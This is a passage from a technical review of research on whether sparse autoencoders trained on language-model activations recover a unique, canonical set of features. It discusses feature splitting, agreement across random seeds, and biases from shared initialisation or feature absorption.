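In 2023, Bricken and colleagues found a latent for text in base64, a way of writing data as letters, digits and a few symbols. In a larger SAE, three latents replaced it, one for letters, one for digits and one for encoded plain text, an example of what is known as feature splitting. Such results led Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, to test whether SAEs of different sizes agree on a unique, complete list of indivisible features.

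In one study, researchers trained eight sparse autoencoders (SAEs) with 768 to 98,304 latents on one 768-dimensional layer of GPT-2 Small, then moved latents from larger SAEs into smaller ones. Adding a latent usually improved the reconstruction if its cosine similarity with every latent in the smaller SAE was below 0.7. Latents with close counterparts usually made the reconstruction worse unless they replaced those counterparts. Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest SAE, 657 had no close counterpart in the smallest one, including one that responded to the phrase "make sure".

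A larger SAE can find new latents even if the list of features is fixed, since a smaller one doesn't have room for all of them. But if the list is fixed, the reconstruction should stop improving once an SAE has enough latents. With 35 to 44 latents active at every size, the error fell from 2.72 for the smallest SAE to 1.21 at 49,152 latents and 1.14 at 98,304, or 128 per dimension. The last doubling still reduced the error by 6%. A fixed list with many rare features would produce the same gradual decline, so these numbers don't show whether such a list exists.

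Splitting and combining are a more serious challenge. Leask and colleagues give the example of a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE might learn six latents, such as "blue" and "square", and use two of them for each picture. An SAE with nine latents can devote one to each combination and use only one at a time. If all nine combinations are equally common, the nine latents are also closer to independent. Describing the six features separately takes about 2.3 bits more per picture than describing them together, compared with about 1.4 bits for the nine combinations. The colour as a whole is independent of the shape as a whole. The latents in each SAE are not independent, because colours exclude each other, as do shapes and combinations.

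To test whether real latents are combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the 49,152 directions of one of their SAEs. The second SAE described each direction with about four of its own 2,304 directions and explained 55% of the variance. If all the directions were random, four would explain only about 7%, so the structure is real. The Einstein latent, for example, combined parts for scientists, famous people, astronomy and German, among others. But the "dog" latent produced by feature absorption would also split into "animal" and a remainder, although the network uses separate directions for the two.

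SAEs may therefore combine features even if the layer has a canonical basis. Leask and colleagues cite work by Anders and colleagues, who found combined latents in toy models. Training increasingly large SAEs on synthetic data with known independent features would separate the explanations. If the latents keep splitting and combining even when the SAE has enough of them to represent every feature, the same behaviour in GPT-2 isn't evidence against a canonical basis. Song and colleagues took a small step in this direction by testing 160 latents on data with 80 features. The surplus latents differed between runs even when the true features had been found. Leask and colleagues say they are uncertain whether canonical units exist.

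### Different random seeds

Training SAEs of the same size with different random seeds tests whether they always learn the same latents. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of TopK SAEs that differed only in their initial weights. They matched latents once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction, and counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time. Two SAEs with 32,768 latents, trained on a layer of Pythia-160M, shared 42% of them. Two with about 131,000 latents, trained on a layer of Llama 3 8B, shared 30%. The proportion of unmatched latents fell only slowly as more SAEs were added. Among nine SAEs for the Pythia layer, about 35% of an average SAE's latents had no partner in any of the other eight, and many of these unmatched latents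 had clear meanings.

Song and colleagues report a score of 0.80 for TopK SAEs on Pythia-160M, which is an average similarity rather than a share of latents. Chance is far lower, at about 0.15 for 16,384 random directions in 768 dimensions. They used half as many latents as Paulo and Belrose, at a different place in the model. They also chose the training settings that gave the highest agreement, so their score shows what is possible with suitable training rather than what a typical SAE achieves.

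The two studies also disagree about which kind of SAE is more consistent. Paulo and Belrose, like Chen and colleagues, found more agreement among SAEs trained with a penalty on activity than among TopK SAEs, whereas Song and colleagues found the opposite. This difference is hard to explain by properties of the layer alone, which suggests that tuning and the measure of agreement also matter.

Some of the disagreement seems to come from incomplete training. Longer training increased the overlap in Paulo and Belrose's experiments, and for one type of SAE in Song and colleagues' study, agreement was still rising after 250,000 steps. SAE size also matters. In Song and colleagues' TopK SAEs, the rarest latents had an average similarity of 0.51 between runs, compared with 0.96 for the most common. They found a similar link between frequency and agreement in synthetic data with far more true features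 than latents, where the SAE lacked the capacity to represent the rare features.

This makes it difficult to interpret Paulo and Belrose's finding that overlap falls as SAEs get larger. The added latents may represent ever rarer features, which are harder to learn consistently and so lower the average. Overlap could therefore fall even if a unique list of features existed, although one might expect such a list to make agreement improve as the number of latents approached the number of features. Following the latents that were already consistent in a smaller SAE would show whether they remain so in a larger one.

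Nelson and colleagues' results on Pythia-160M are harder to reconcile with a canonical basis. The five-step encoder, which had nearly eliminated disagreement on synthetic data, again reduced reconstruction error, from 0.179 to 0.148, but the similarity of the directions between runs fell from 0.86 to 0.80. The same happened in an image model. Nelson and colleagues blame the optimisation, but one would also expect this pattern if several sets of directions fit the layer about equally well.

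Synthetic data with independent features could help decide between these explanations if they otherwise resembled the real layer, with similar covariances, activity rates and reconstruction errors. If SAEs agreed much better on such data than on the layer, the usual training failures would not fully explain the disagreement on the layer. If SAEs agreed equally badly on both, their disagreement on the layer would be little evidence about uniqueness. Plascencia's data don't resemble a language model's activations closely enough for this comparison.

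Comparing subspaces can also help distinguish a feature that an SAE missed from one that has no unique direction. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) estimated how likely each latent was to have a similar counterpart in an independently trained SAE. The stable latents carried most of the information needed for reconstruction and for the model's predictions. The unstable ones had little effect individually and mostly responded to rare patterns in wording. However, the unstable latents in different SAEs seemed to divide up the same low-dimensional subspaces in different ways. SAEs trained on synthetic data whose features occupied such subspaces also recovered the subspaces but not the same latents.

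The directions within each subspace may not be unique, as with the two axes of a continuous circle. This explains the result better than training missing these features at random, in which case we would not expect the subspaces to reappear. The wrong number of latents could also contribute, because seven latents would divide a circle at different places than eight. This test works only for subspaces with far fewer than m dimensions, because any m linearly independent directions span the whole activation space.

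### Agreement caused by a shared bias

Even if better training made all SAEs agree, they could agree because they share a bias. Paulo and Belrose give an example from Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for the Gemma 2 models. Balagansky and colleagues had matched latents between its SAEs for neighbouring layers. Paulo and Belrose learned from the developers that all the SAEs had started from the same random seed, so the matches probably depend partly on the common starting point.

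Shi and colleagues describe work by Korznikov and colleagues (2026) in which SAEs whose directions barely moved from their random initial values scored nearly as well as fully trained SAEs on several evaluations. Two such SAEs with the same seed would agree almost perfectly and score well, even though neither had learned its directions from the data.

Training with different seeds removes this bias but not the one that comes from the objective. When one feature is the parent of another, as "animal" is of "dog", independently trained SAEs can all learn "animal but not dog", because the objective rewards absorption. Checking the meaning of the latents doesn't solve the problem. Song and colleagues had a language model rate, from 1 to 10, how similar the explanations of matched latents were. The average rating was 8.3 for the pairs with the most similar directions and 1.7 for those with the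 least similar. This confirms that latents with similar directions tend to respond to similar text, but the same absorbed latent in two SAEs would also get a high rating.

One way to look for such a bias is to compare methods with different objectives, such as an SAE and a cumulant-based ICA method. Another is to train SAEs on Gaussian vectors with the same mean and covariances as the layer's activations. ICA can't identify unique directions in Gaussian data, so any agreement between these SAEs would come from the covariances and the training method. Only agreement above that level between SAEs trained on the real activations could count as evidence for a canonical basis.
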